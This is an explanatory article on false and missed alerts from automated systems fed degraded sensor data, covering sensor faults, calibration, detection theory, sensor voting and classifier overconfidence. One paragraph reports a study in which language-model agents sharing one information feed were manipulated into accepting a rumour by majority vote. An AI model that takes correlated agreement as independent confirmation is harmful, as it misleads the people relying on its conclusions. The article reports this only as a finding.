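# False alerts from automated systems fed with degraded sensor data

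## How a sensor stream becomes an alert, and how it can degrade

An automated alerting system takes measurements from one or more sensors, calculates how closely they resemble some event, and sends an alert if the resemblance passes a set level. Smoke detectors, hospital bedside monitors, earthquake warning networks and tank-overflow alarms work this way. A false alarm is an alert sent when the event did not occur, and bad input is one cause. In December 2025, for example, the US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake warning system, ShakeAlert, sent out a warning of a magnitude-5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) lists failed communications and a malfunctioning seismometer among the causes. Bad input can also prevent an alert during a real event.

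### From reading to alert

An alerting pipeline, which turns sensor readings into alerts, has much the same stages everywhere. For example, a gauge might measure the water level in a tank once a second so that a system can send an alert when the tank fills abnormally.

The gauge turns the height of the water into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into one number per second, rounded to the converter's smallest step. The readings therefore miss anything the water did between samples and any movement beyond the gauge's range. Rounding can also make a stuck gauge harder to detect. A gauge with fine resolution almost never gives the same number six times in a row, so six identical values suggest that it has stuck, but a coarse gauge in still water often repeats values when it is working normally. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming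 Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) describes a monitoring program that switches off its checks for exact repeats on such coarse channels.

The number then travels, typically from a controller to a supervisory computer and on to a database. It arrives with a timestamp, but often without the state of the instrument, such as its battery voltage, or a record of what each relay did to the value. Klymenko remarks that the operator receiving it usually has no way to audit the route.

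The next step is preprocessing, which usually means filtering, scaling and filling gaps. Filtering removes isolated outliers. Klymenko's program compares each reading with the median of the last 11 and replaces the reading with that median if the difference exceeds a threshold of at least 4.5 times the normal noise. A genuine surge shorter than six seconds would be replaced too, because the median doesn't follow a change until six of the 11 values have moved. The program keeps each replacement visible as a separate event, whereas a plain median filter leaves no trace of it.

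Scaling makes channels in different units comparable. It subtracts the mean of the training data (the past recordings from which developers built the model) and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}}$$

The reading loses its physical unit at this point. Suppose the tank level averaged 200 cm in the training data, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the network loses a reading and writes zero instead, the model receives −20, or 20 standard deviations below the mean, which is far outside its training data. Live systems commonly fill gaps by repeating the last valid value until a new one arrives. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* that a model fed this way gets no indication that anything was missing.

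From the prepared readings the system computes a score, a number that expresses how event-like they are. One of the scores in Klymenko's program is a running total,

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

where $z_t$ is the gap between the latest reading and the predicted one, in units of its expected random variation. The threshold is 8. Five readings in a row at 2.5 units above prediction bring the total to 10 and trigger the alert. Without a filter upstream, a single reading 10.5 units too high also brings it to 10. The score retains the accumulated excess and drops the shape of the signal that produced it, which was the best clue to whether the water or the wiring had moved.

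The threshold then drops the margin as well. A score of 8.1 and a score of 80 produce the same alert.

Large systems add more steps between the sensors and the alert. ShakeAlert feeds ground-motion readings from many stations into algorithms that estimate an earthquake's size and location, merges the estimates, and publishes a message if the result meets its publication threshold. The message contains the merged estimate and maps of expected shaking, but not the original readings.

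### Faults in the sensor and faults on the way

Let $x_t$ be the true water level and $y_t$ the number that reaches the software. Klymenko writes

$$y_t = \mathcal{D}_t\big(h(x_t) + b_t + n_t\big).$$

Here $h$ is the sensor's conversion of level into reading, $b_t$ its bias, $n_t$ random noise, and $\mathcal{D}_t$ whatever happens to the value between the sensor and the software (nothing, if the route is healthy). A sensor fault changes $h$, the bias or the amount of noise, so the reading is wrong from the start. A data-path fault changes $\mathcal{D}_t$, so the sensor works but its reading is replaced, repeated, delayed or lost on the way to the software. Mistaking a data-path fault for a sensor fault sends a technician to a working gauge.

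The table lists the main faults. Most of the formulas follow *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, but those for missing data and attenuation follow Windmann and colleagues. The causes come from Windmann and colleagues and from *Sensor Faults* (Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan), an older study of sensor networks outdoors and in buildings. In the formulas, $x_k$ is the healthy reading at step $k$, and the fault begins at step $\tau$.

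| Fault | Recorded value while the fault lasts | A known cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at | $s$, a constant | low battery |
| Spike | $x_k + \delta_k$, with $\delta_k$ large and brief | short circuit, or a software error in logging |
| Drift | $x_k + d(k-\tau)$, with $d$ steadily rising or falling | sensor wear |
| Excess noise | $x_k + \varepsilon_k$, with $\varepsilon_k$ random | low supply voltage |
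| Missing data | none; after gap-filling, $x_{\tau-1}$ | maintenance or a power cut |
| Attenuation | $\theta x_k$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1 | sensor wear |

Fault names vary more between papers than the table suggests, even though *Sensor Network Data Fault Types*, by Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, proposed a common scheme early on. Windmann and colleagues use "drift" for a constant offset, while *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) calls that "bias" and reserves "drift" for gradual change. A spike lasts one time step in Windmann and colleagues' paper but can last several in *Tureis*. Anyone reading that a method copes with drift should check which formula the testers used.

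Some symptoms indicate whether a fault is in the instrument or in the data path after it. Klymenko attributes growing noise and saturation (a reading pinned at its ceiling) to the instrument, and zeros, missing values and exact replays of an earlier segment to the data path. Other symptoms can come from either. A spike can come from a short circuit in the sensor or from the logging software, and a gap filled with the last valid value produces the same flat line as a stuck gauge. Engineers could mark every filled gap for the model, but the markers would not reveal a stuck gauge, which keeps delivering plausible numbers.

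Timing faults leave each value believable but place it at the wrong time. In an example from Windmann and colleagues, a clock error stretches the readings 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to twice their duration. The software receives 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, so a fast rise looks like a slow one.

One failure can also corrupt several channels at once, which makes it a common-cause fault. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every temperature sensor. A rule that waits for several sensors to agree gives little protection against such a fault, since the fault itself can make their readings agree.

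Any of these can suppress an alert as easily as cause one. A gauge stuck at a normal level will never register an overflow. Attenuation can delay an alert. If a worn sensor passes on only a quarter of each departure, the 2.5-unit excess from the earlier example shrinks to 0.625. Each reading then adds 0.125 to the running total instead of 2, and the alert comes after 65 seconds instead of five. This assumes the prediction stays fixed. If it adapts to recent readings, it may catch up with them before the alert is due, and no alert will come.

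### Corrupted data and ambiguous data

All the faults described above produce corrupted data, meaning inaccurate measurements. Data can also be ambiguous, meaning accurate but consistent with more than one explanation. For example, a seismometer beside a busy road can correctly record the vibration from a passing lorry, but a second or two of that record may also fit a small earthquake. Repairing the seismometer wouldn't help, because the system needs information from another source to tell the two apart.

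Software that has only $y_t$ cannot always make this distinction. Klymenko proves this for the simplest case, in which the data path is healthy and the gauge reads the level directly. At some moment, either the water level or the gauge's bias rises by an amount $a$. Both changes give $y_t = x_t + b_t + a + n_t$ with the same noise, so the readings have the same probability distribution in both cases, and no test on that one stream can tell them apart better than chance.

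A physical limit can expose some faulty readings. In one of Klymenko's simulated tanks, the pump can change the level by at most 0.075 cm a second. If the reading jumps by 4 cm in ten seconds, the gauge must be wrong, because the level can change by only 0.75 cm in that time. But a gauge that drifts upward by 0.05 cm a second stays within the limit and looks exactly like a tank filling. A second sensor that measures the level's rate of change would distinguish the two. The running sum of its readings tracks the actual change in level and is unaffected by the gauge's bias. Under drift, the gap between that sum and the gauge reading grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated random error grows only with the square root of time.

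Wrong conversion constants are even harder to detect, because the error may be there from the first day. Sharma and colleagues mention an outdoor thermometer that reads too high by a constant amount. Its record still rises by day and falls by night, so its shape looks normal.

### Counting alerts and measuring confidence

Each monitored period has one of four outcomes, shown below with invented counts for 1,000 hours of monitoring, 20 of which contained an event.

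| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 hits | 49 false alarms |
| No alert | 2 misses | 931 correct silences |

The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free periods in which an alert goes out, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real events, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Although the same 49 false alarms are used to calculate both figures, a system can score well on one and poorly on the other. Some authors, including Klymenko, count false alarms per monitored hour. This avoids dividing time into periods, but the result does not convert directly into either percentage.

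Some scores, like the running total above, are not probabilities. But many alerting systems use a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category and attaches a probability to every category. Its confidence is the probability it gives to its answer. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, defines a model as calibrated if, for every value of $c$, it is correct a proportion $c$ of the time when its confidence is $c$. For example, if a calibrated model gives ten answers with confidence 0.7, seven should be right.

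The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

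The gaps are weighted because a plain sum depends on how unevenly the answers fill the bins, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. Pavlovic works through a toy classifier that labels nine pictures as cat, dog or toad, using five equal-width bins, two of which stay empty.

| Confidence | Answers | Share correct | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
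| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is 0.104. It understates the largest gap, which is in the bin where the classifier's confidence is highest. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests also checking the maximum gap in applications where such errors are unacceptable.

ECE has other weaknesses that matter for alerts. Its value depends on how the answers are binned. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives 15 as the usual number of bins, and regrouping Pavlovic's nine answers into ten bins raises the ECE from 0.104 to about 0.18. For a yes-or-no classifier, *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a variant that compares the predicted probability of the event with how often it occurred. A system that put the probability at 2% in every one of the 1,000 hours above would have an ECE of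 zero under this variant, but it would be useless because it never singles out an hour. Rare but serious failures also have little effect on ECE. If one input in a thousand comes from a broken sensor, the answers to those inputs can add at most 0.001 to the ECE, even if every one is wrong and has a confidence of 100%.

### What "optimised" means

Developers call a system optimised when they have chosen the model and threshold that do best on past data. They fit many candidate models to recordings, keep the one with the lowest error on held-back recordings, and pick a threshold that gives an acceptable trade-off between misses and false alarms on similar recordings. In Klymenko's program, the choice of thresholds depends on a short stretch of data. The program uses 300 readings to estimate a channel's noise, then runs for another 300 without issuing alerts while it records the level that two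 of its statistics exceed only once in a thousand readings. It sets the thresholds for those two at 1.25 times that level, subject to a fixed minimum. At one reading a second, the second stage lasts five minutes. If the gauge was healthy then but becomes noisy a year later, the old once-in-a-thousand level no longer applies.

The general name for this mismatch is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. A new pump that fills the tank faster is enough to cause it. Faults are also a frequent cause, but ordinary testing tends to miss them. Windmann and colleagues observe that evaluations often select forecasting models by their error under normal conditions, without examining how the models behave when a sensor fails. Similarly, an ECE measured on clean recordings doesn't show how well calibrated the model is on degraded ones.

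### Kinds of evidence

A proof like Klymenko's covers every system that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show how often faults such as gauge drift occur. When experimenters inject faults into recorded data, they know which readings are false and when the faults began, but they invented the faults themselves. Klymenko names this as a threat to the validity of the tests, and Windmann and colleagues present their strongest settings as stress tests, not as estimates of how badly or how often sensors fail in the field.

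Records from systems in service give frequencies under real conditions, but they leave causes uncertain because someone has to decide afterwards whether each alert was false, and a missed event may leave no record. Investigations of single alerts can trace a fault through every stage of the pipeline, sometimes to the individual station. However, investigators pick cases where something visibly went wrong, so even many investigations can't establish a rate. Experiments on people who receive alerts can vary the false-alarm rate while holding the rest of the task fixed, which no hospital or control room could do. A volunteer in a one-hour session, though, has less at stake than an operator on a night shift and may see more events in that hour than the operator sees in a month.

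## What a yes-or-no alert leaves out, in probability terms

An alerting system must decide whether to alert based on evidence that is rarely conclusive. Statistical decision theory gives the best rule for that decision if the designer knows how likely each reading is with and without a real problem. The theory also shows what information the recipient loses when the system reports only its decision.

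### The likelihood-ratio test

Suppose a tank gauge delivers one reading $y$ per monitoring window, and the tank is either filling abnormally (an event) or behaving normally (quiet). Let $p_1(y)$ and $p_0(y)$ be the probability densities of the reading in those two situations, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ the probabilities of the situations themselves. A miss costs $c_M$, a false alarm costs $c_F$, and correct decisions cost nothing. Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, derives the best rule by writing out the expected cost. Any rule amounts to a set $A$ of readings that trigger an alert, and its cost per window is

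$$C = \int_{A} c_F\,\pi_0\,p_0(y)\,dy \;+\; \int_{\text{not } A} c_M\,\pi_1\,p_1(y)\,dy.$$

Every possible reading adds to exactly one of the two integrals. The total is therefore lowest when each reading goes where it adds less, which means alerting whenever

$$\frac{p_1(y)}{p_0(y)} > \frac{\pi_0\, c_F}{\pi_1\, c_M}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is during an event than in quiet. The right side is a constant that the designer can calculate in advance. An ideal score is therefore the likelihood ratio itself, or any number that rises and falls with it. An equivalent rule is to alert whenever the probability of an event, given the reading, exceeds $c_F/(c_F + c_M)$.

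An example with invented numbers shows how much the costs matter. Suppose an event occurs in one window out of 10,000. The water-level reading $y$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and its mean is 0 when there is no event and 5.36 during one. The likelihood ratio is then $e^{5.36y - 14.36}$, which rises with $y$, so a threshold on the ratio is also a threshold on the water level.

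| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Alert above | False alarms per million quiet windows | Events caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 4.40 | 5 | 83% |
| 38 | 263 | 3.72 | 100 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.68 | 3,700 | 99.6% |

Low precision alone doesn't indicate bad design. In the bottom row, only 2.6% of alerts correspond to real events, even though the gauge is healthy and no rule based on its reading has a lower expected cost.

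### What one bit discards

In the middle row, where the threshold is 3.72, an alert is 9,500 times as probable during an event (0.95) as in quiet (0.0001). An alert therefore raises the probability of an event from 0.01% to about 49%. But the 49% is an average over very different readings. A reading right at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 263, which raises the probability to only 2.6%. A reading of 5.36 has a ratio of 1.7 million, which raises it to 99.4%. Both readings produce the same alert, so the recipient can't tell them apart.

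The general principle is the data-processing inequality, which Pensia, Jog and Loh (2022), in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, state for a whole family of measures of how different two probability distributions are. If $D$ is one of these measures and $T$ is any processing step, such as a filter or a threshold, then

$$D(Tp,\,Tq) \le D(p,\,q).$$

Processing can leave two situations as distinguishable as they were or make them less so, and no later step can recover the lost information.

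Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of readings. It runs from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable). A single bit can preserve this distance for one pair of situations. Pensia and colleagues describe Scheffé's test, which does so by reporting only which of the two situations makes the reading more probable. But a bit that works well for one pair may be nearly useless for another. For example, a gauge may be pinned at 10, the top of its scale. An event produces a reading that high about twice in a million windows, so the distance between the pinned gauge's raw readings and an event's is close to 1. Once a threshold reduces each reading to a yes-or-no alert, the pinned gauge alerts every time and an event alerts 95% of the time, so the distance falls to 0.05.

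Pensia and colleagues also calculate how many extra readings would make up for the loss. For telling two known situations apart, the increase is modest: one-bit messages multiply the number of readings needed by at most a factor proportional to its logarithm. A follow-up, *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025), extends the underlying inequality to a wider class of measures. The increase can be much larger with $M$ possible situations. The number of readings needed grows only with the logarithm of $M$ when the receiver has the raw data, but in the worst cases it grows at least in proportion to $M$ when each reading arrives as a short message. An operator has this larger problem when trying to work out from alerts alone which of many faults or events is responsible. These results also assume that every reading is an independent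 draw. A stuck gauge keeps repeating the same reading, so its later alerts add almost no information.

### The missing hypothesis

The likelihood-ratio test is optimal for the situations the designer specified. If those are only "event" and "quiet", the test must assign every reading to one of them. A reading of 10 is very improbable during an event, but it is about $10^{17}$ times less probable in quiet, so the test treats it as overwhelming evidence of an event.

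A third possibility is a faulty gauge, which we assume has a probability of 0.01 per window and triggers an alert 30% of the time. We ignore the rare windows in which a fault and an event coincide.

| State | Probability | Chance of an alert | Alerts per million windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Quiet | 0.9899 | 0.0001 | 99 |
| Fault | 0.01 | 0.3 | 3,000 |

Without the fault row, precision is about 49%. With it, precision is

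$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9899 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.3} \approx 0.03,$$

or about 3%. Tests on clean recordings would show the first figure, and the control room would experience the second.

Making faults ten times rarer would raise precision from 3.0% to 19%, while eliminating false alarms in quiet would raise it only to 3.1%. Faults have the larger effect because they are 100 times as common as events, and an alert is only about three times as probable during an event as during a fault. An alert is 9,500 times as probable during an event as in quiet.

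Sending the reading along with the alert would help only a little. Suppose a faulty gauge returns any value from −11 to 10 with equal probability, so that about 30% of its readings exceed the threshold. Even a reading near 5.36, the value that most strongly indicates an event, then implies only about an 8% probability of one. The readings are ambiguous even before the threshold is applied, so the recipient needs other evidence, such as the gauge's recent history or a second instrument.

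The designer can still improve the rule by adding the fault to the cost calculation. With $\pi_F$ as the probability of a fault and $p_F(y)$ as the density of readings from a faulty gauge, the best rule is to alert when

$$c_M\,\pi_1\,p_1(y) > c_F\,\big[\pi_0\,p_0(y) + \pi_F\,p_F(y)\big].$$

If a miss is as bad as 38 false alarms, the system should now alert only for readings between about 4.0 and 6.9. This change more than halves the false alarms and cuts the expected loss by about 40%, but it also lowers the share of events caught from 95% to 85%. The upper limit is also risky because real events may not resemble the modelled ones. A flood larger than any the designer imagined would push the reading past 6.9 and produce no alert. With a third output that sends such readings to a person for checking, the system would not have to classify them as events or non-events.

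A model that follows the sensor over time can do better, as Russell and Norvig (2002) show with a robot's battery meter. The meter reads 5 (charged) twenty times in a row and then drops to 0. If the robot's program allows only for small random errors, two zeros raise the probability of an empty battery almost to 1, and the robot should presumably send a distress signal and shut down. If the program also allows a 3% chance that the meter wrongly returns 0 at any moment, a brief glitch no longer has this effect. If the zeros continue, however, the probability of an empty battery is again close to 1 by the fifth zero.

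Adding a variable for the state of the meter handles both cases. The meter has a 0.001 chance of breaking at each step and no chance of recovery. Under a long run of zeros, the probability that the meter is broken climbs to nearly 1, and the estimated charge stays reasonable. After a two-reading glitch, that probability rises briefly and falls back once the meter reads 5 again. But once the program treats the meter as broken, it can only estimate the charge from the battery's usual rate of drain, so it would miss a sudden real drain.

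### Voting among sensors

A common defence against a single bad sensor is to require several to agree. Suppose five sensors each trigger falsely with probability 0.001 per window, independently of one another, and the system alerts when at least four trigger. The probability of a false alarm is

$$5 \times 0.001^4 \times 0.999 + 0.001^5 \approx 5 \times 10^{-12},$$

or about five in a trillion windows.

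Now let three of the sensors share a communications link that fails once in 100,000 windows and triggers all three when it does. Only one of the other two then has to trigger falsely to complete the vote, which has a probability of $1 - 0.999^2 \approx 0.002$. The shared link contributes

$$0.00001 \times 0.002 = 2 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about two false alarms in 100 million windows, some 4,000 times the earlier figure. A link failure combined with one unrelated bad sensor is a plausible route to a false alarm, and the false earthquake alert of December 2025 involved both kinds of fault.

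Halving each sensor's false-trigger probability makes independent false alarms 16 times rarer but only halves the probability of those that start with a link failure. If the link served four sensors, its failure alone would produce enough votes to trigger an alert, and no improvement to the sensors would bring the false-alarm probability below one in 100,000.

Whether a 4,000-fold increase in false alerts matters depends on how rare the event is. If each sensor detects 95% of events and one window in 10,000 contains an event, precision stays above 99.9% even with the shared link. If only one window in 100 million contains an event, or about one event every three years with one-second windows, the link reduces precision from above 99.9% to about 33%.

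Measured values for the shared failure are hard to find. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, which analyses failure reports from the Norwegian oil and gas industry, notes that engineers often assume that a certain fraction of failures share a cause, and that few people outside the nuclear industry have studied the field experience systematically. Tests of individual sensors can supply the independent part of the calculation, but the value for the shared failure, which dominates the result, is often an assumption.

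A shared failure can even make stronger agreement less convincing. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models this for police line-ups. A witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, but in 1% of line-ups, bias leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Beyond a certain number, each further identification is stronger evidence of a biased line-up than of guilt, so the probability of guilt falls back towards 50%.

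Gunn and colleagues conclude that a system open to such failures needs an upper threshold on agreement as well as a lower one. This advice applies best where honest witnesses often disagree, which makes unanimity suspicious. It applies less well to good sensors. Five sensors that each independently catch 95% of events will all trigger in 77% of events, so a rule that rejected unanimous detections would discard most of the real ones.

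The problem also affects AI agents. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed of information still accepted a rumour more than half the time when the experimenters combined their answers by majority vote. Their agreement came from the same evidence, so it only looked like independent confirmation.

### The theory of combining local decisions

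Counting votes is a special case of a more general rule. Engineers began developing the theory of distributed detection in the early 1980s, mainly for military surveillance, where radars and sonars could not send all their data to one place. Tenney and Sandell's 1981 paper dealt with sensors that each make a yes-or-no decision about the same phenomenon. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews the result for two sensors whose errors are penalized jointly. Each sensor should still apply a likelihood-ratio test, but the best threshold for one depends on the rule the other uses. A technician who raises the threshold on one troublesome sensor may therefore leave the other with the wrong threshold.

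Tenney and Sandell did not design a method for merging the decisions. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, supplied one. If sensor $i$ triggers with probability $d_i$ during an event and $f_i$ otherwise, the central computer should alert when

$$\sum_{i\,:\,\text{yes}} \log\frac{d_i}{f_i} \;+\; \sum_{i\,:\,\text{no}} \log\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i} \;>\; \log\frac{\pi_0\, c_F}{\pi_1\, c_M}.$$

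This rule is the likelihood-ratio test applied to the sensors' yes-or-no votes instead of their readings. It gives a "yes" from a reliable sensor more weight than one from a poor sensor. When all the sensors are equally good, it alerts if at least $k$ of the $n$ sensors trigger.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that the rule needs every sensor's error rates, the probability of an event and the costs. Sensor faults can make these error rates wrong. With natural logarithms, a "yes" from the healthy tank gauge (0.95 against 0.0001) has a weight of 9.2. If the gauge breaks and starts triggering 30% of the time whether or not there is an event, its vote carries no information and should have a weight of zero, but a central computer that still uses the old error rates keeps adding 9.2 for each "yes". Viswanathan and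 Varshney describe one response, which is to discount each sensor's decision to allow for an unknown chance that the sensor is defective or jammed.

The sums in the rule also depend on conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether an event is happening, one sensor's decision gives no further information about another's. A shared link, a shared power supply, or weather that disturbs several instruments at once breaks this assumption. The best test at each sensor is then no longer a simple threshold on its own likelihood ratio, and Viswanathan and Varshney describe the optimal solution as generally intractable.

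If the rules at the individual sensors are already fixed, the central computer can still account for dependence between their decisions. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair–Varshney rule with correlation coefficients for every pair of sensors, every group of three, and so on. Five sensors require 26 coefficients for when there is no event and another 26 for when there is one, and twenty sensors would require more than a million of each. Estimating them would take many recorded failures in which several sensors went wrong together, and operators have few examples of those.

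Sensors that send yes-or-no votes instead of readings discard information that could reduce false alarms. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) calculates the loss for four independent sensors, each with a 5% false-alarm probability and a 95% chance of detecting an event. With one bit from each sensor, the combined system had a false-alarm probability of 1.4% and detected 99.95% of events. With raw readings, the false-alarm probability fell to 0.1% and detection rose to 99.98%. Adding a second bit from each sensor, to indicate whether its reading was close to the threshold or well clear of it, gave a false-alarm probability of 0.13% at 99.98% detection, almost as good as the raw data.

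The second bit recovers most of the lost strength of evidence, but it doesn't indicate whether the sensor is working. A gauge stuck at 10 is far from the threshold, so its false vote would be marked as confident. To guard against faults, the second bit would have to report something else, such as a failed self-test or a reading that hasn't changed for an hour.

### The case for yes-or-no alerts

Binary alerts can still be a good choice, since many actions are themselves binary, such as shutting a valve or braking a train. If a recipient is deciding whether to take one action, has no other information to add, and weighs false alarms against missed events as the designer does, the optimal alert gives the same answer the recipient would have worked out from the full readings. The alert leaves out useful information when recipients want to combine it with other evidence or when they weigh those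 errors differently. For example, a train operator and a surgeon may want quite different thresholds for the same earthquake warning, but a yes-or-no alert gives them both the same one.

Short messages also have practical advantages. Viswanathan and Varshney list lower bandwidth, lower cost and greater reliability among the reasons for processing data at the sensor, and note that good local processing can keep the loss of performance small. When a warning comes only seconds ahead, an instruction that needs no interpretation leaves more time to act than a graded alert, which carries more information but takes time to read.

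The harm from missing a real event can also justify many false alarms. At a precision of 3%, the faulty-gauge example produces about 33 false alarms for every real event. Responding to every alert is still worthwhile if a miss does more harm than 33 false alarms, as it easily could if the tank holds fuel. Process plant designers often apply this reasoning to the sensors themselves. According to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, they make most of these safety systems shut the process down in response to certain component failures or a loss of power, and accept some unnecessary shutdowns as a side effect. Otherwise, such a fault would disable the safety system while the plant kept running.

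The argument depends on an accurate figure for the cost of a false alarm, and designers can easily set it too low. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) counts lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while the plant restarts, so a false alarm can itself endanger people. The cost-based threshold also treats $c_F$ as fixed, so the hundredth false alarm counts as much as the first. If people respond more slowly after each one, its true cost includes some of the harm from the next real event, and the best threshold is higher than the formula suggests.

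## Why a classifier can be most confident on broken input

The likelihood-ratio test needs the probability of each reading with and without an event, and designers seldom know either. Many systems therefore use a classifier, which learns its score from labelled recordings. When a sensor breaks, the probability that common types of classifier give to an event can move towards 0% or 100%, rather than towards 50% as operators might expect. The probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between the known classes, and a fault can put the input far from that boundary.

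### How distance becomes confidence

Suppose a classifier monitors one sensor, and every reading in its training data lies between 0 and 4. Quiet readings cluster near 0 and event readings near 4, with densities proportional to $e^{-x}$ and $e^{x}$, and the training data contain equal numbers of both. The classifier learns the log-odds of an event, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event:

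$$z = 2x - 4.$$

For these data the formula is exactly right at every reading from 0 to 4. The sigmoid function turns the log-odds into a probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

| Reading | Log-odds | Probability of an event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.9999999 |

The decision boundary is at 2, and each unit above it multiplies the odds of an event by about 7.4. If the sensor sticks at full scale, 10, the classifier puts those odds at almost nine million to one. The training data don't support that figure, because they contain no reading above 4 of either kind, and the classifier gets it by extending a straight line for the log-odds beyond them.

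If a sensor sticks at 0, the classifier puts the probability of an event at about 2% and keeps it there throughout a real event, so it confidently raises no alert. Low confidence would reveal the fault only if the sensor stuck near 2. If the sensor is equally likely to stick anywhere between 0 and 10, there is a 71% chance that the classifier's confidence in its answer will exceed 95%.

### Comparing only the known classes

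With more than two classes, a classifier usually computes one score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two classes, the softmax probability of each class is the sigmoid of its score minus the other's. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they reflect only how the classes compare. They always sum to 1, even for an input that resembles none of the classes. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs, which will label a picture of a pizza as a cat or a dog.

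Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat–dog classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. Training did not require the classifier to learn what distinguishes either animal from an aeroplane. In their tests of 14 image classifiers, a confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

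Low confidence is a better sign of ambiguous data than of corrupted data. Li and colleagues found it in ordinary photographs that contain several objects, where more than one label is correct. Similarly, a classifier may be uncertain when a seismometer records a lorry, but it is confident when the seismometer is broken.

### What happens far from the training data

A deep network can bend its decision boundary into complicated shapes, but far from the training data, a large family of these networks extrapolates in a straight line, as the one-sensor formula does. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

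The family consists of networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$. It includes networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and with average or max pooling. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within region $r$ its class scores are a linear function plus a constant,

$$f(x) = V_r x + a_r,$$

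where each row of $V_r$ holds the slopes of one class's score.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit and that no region has two identical rows, so no two classes have scores that rise and fall in exactly the same way. Then for almost every input $x$, some class's softmax probability approaches 1 as $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$.

The proof follows the input outward along the ray $\alpha x$. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and later return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every class score is a straight line in $\alpha$. Except for a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie, one class $k$ has the steepest line, and its probability is

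$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\alpha g_j + c_j}}.$$

Here $g_j$ is the positive difference in slope between class $k$ and class $j$, and $c_j$ is a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the probability goes to 1. Class $k$ may be "event" or "no event", so the theorem covers confident reports of no event as well as confident false alarms.

Scaling up an input by a small factor can be enough to make a classifier highly confident. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others.

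Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all the scores by a constant chosen using ordinary data. The gaps between scores still grow without limit as readings become more extreme, so the method helps only over a limited range. For example, dividing the one-sensor log-odds by 2 lowers the probability at a reading of 10 only to 0.9997.

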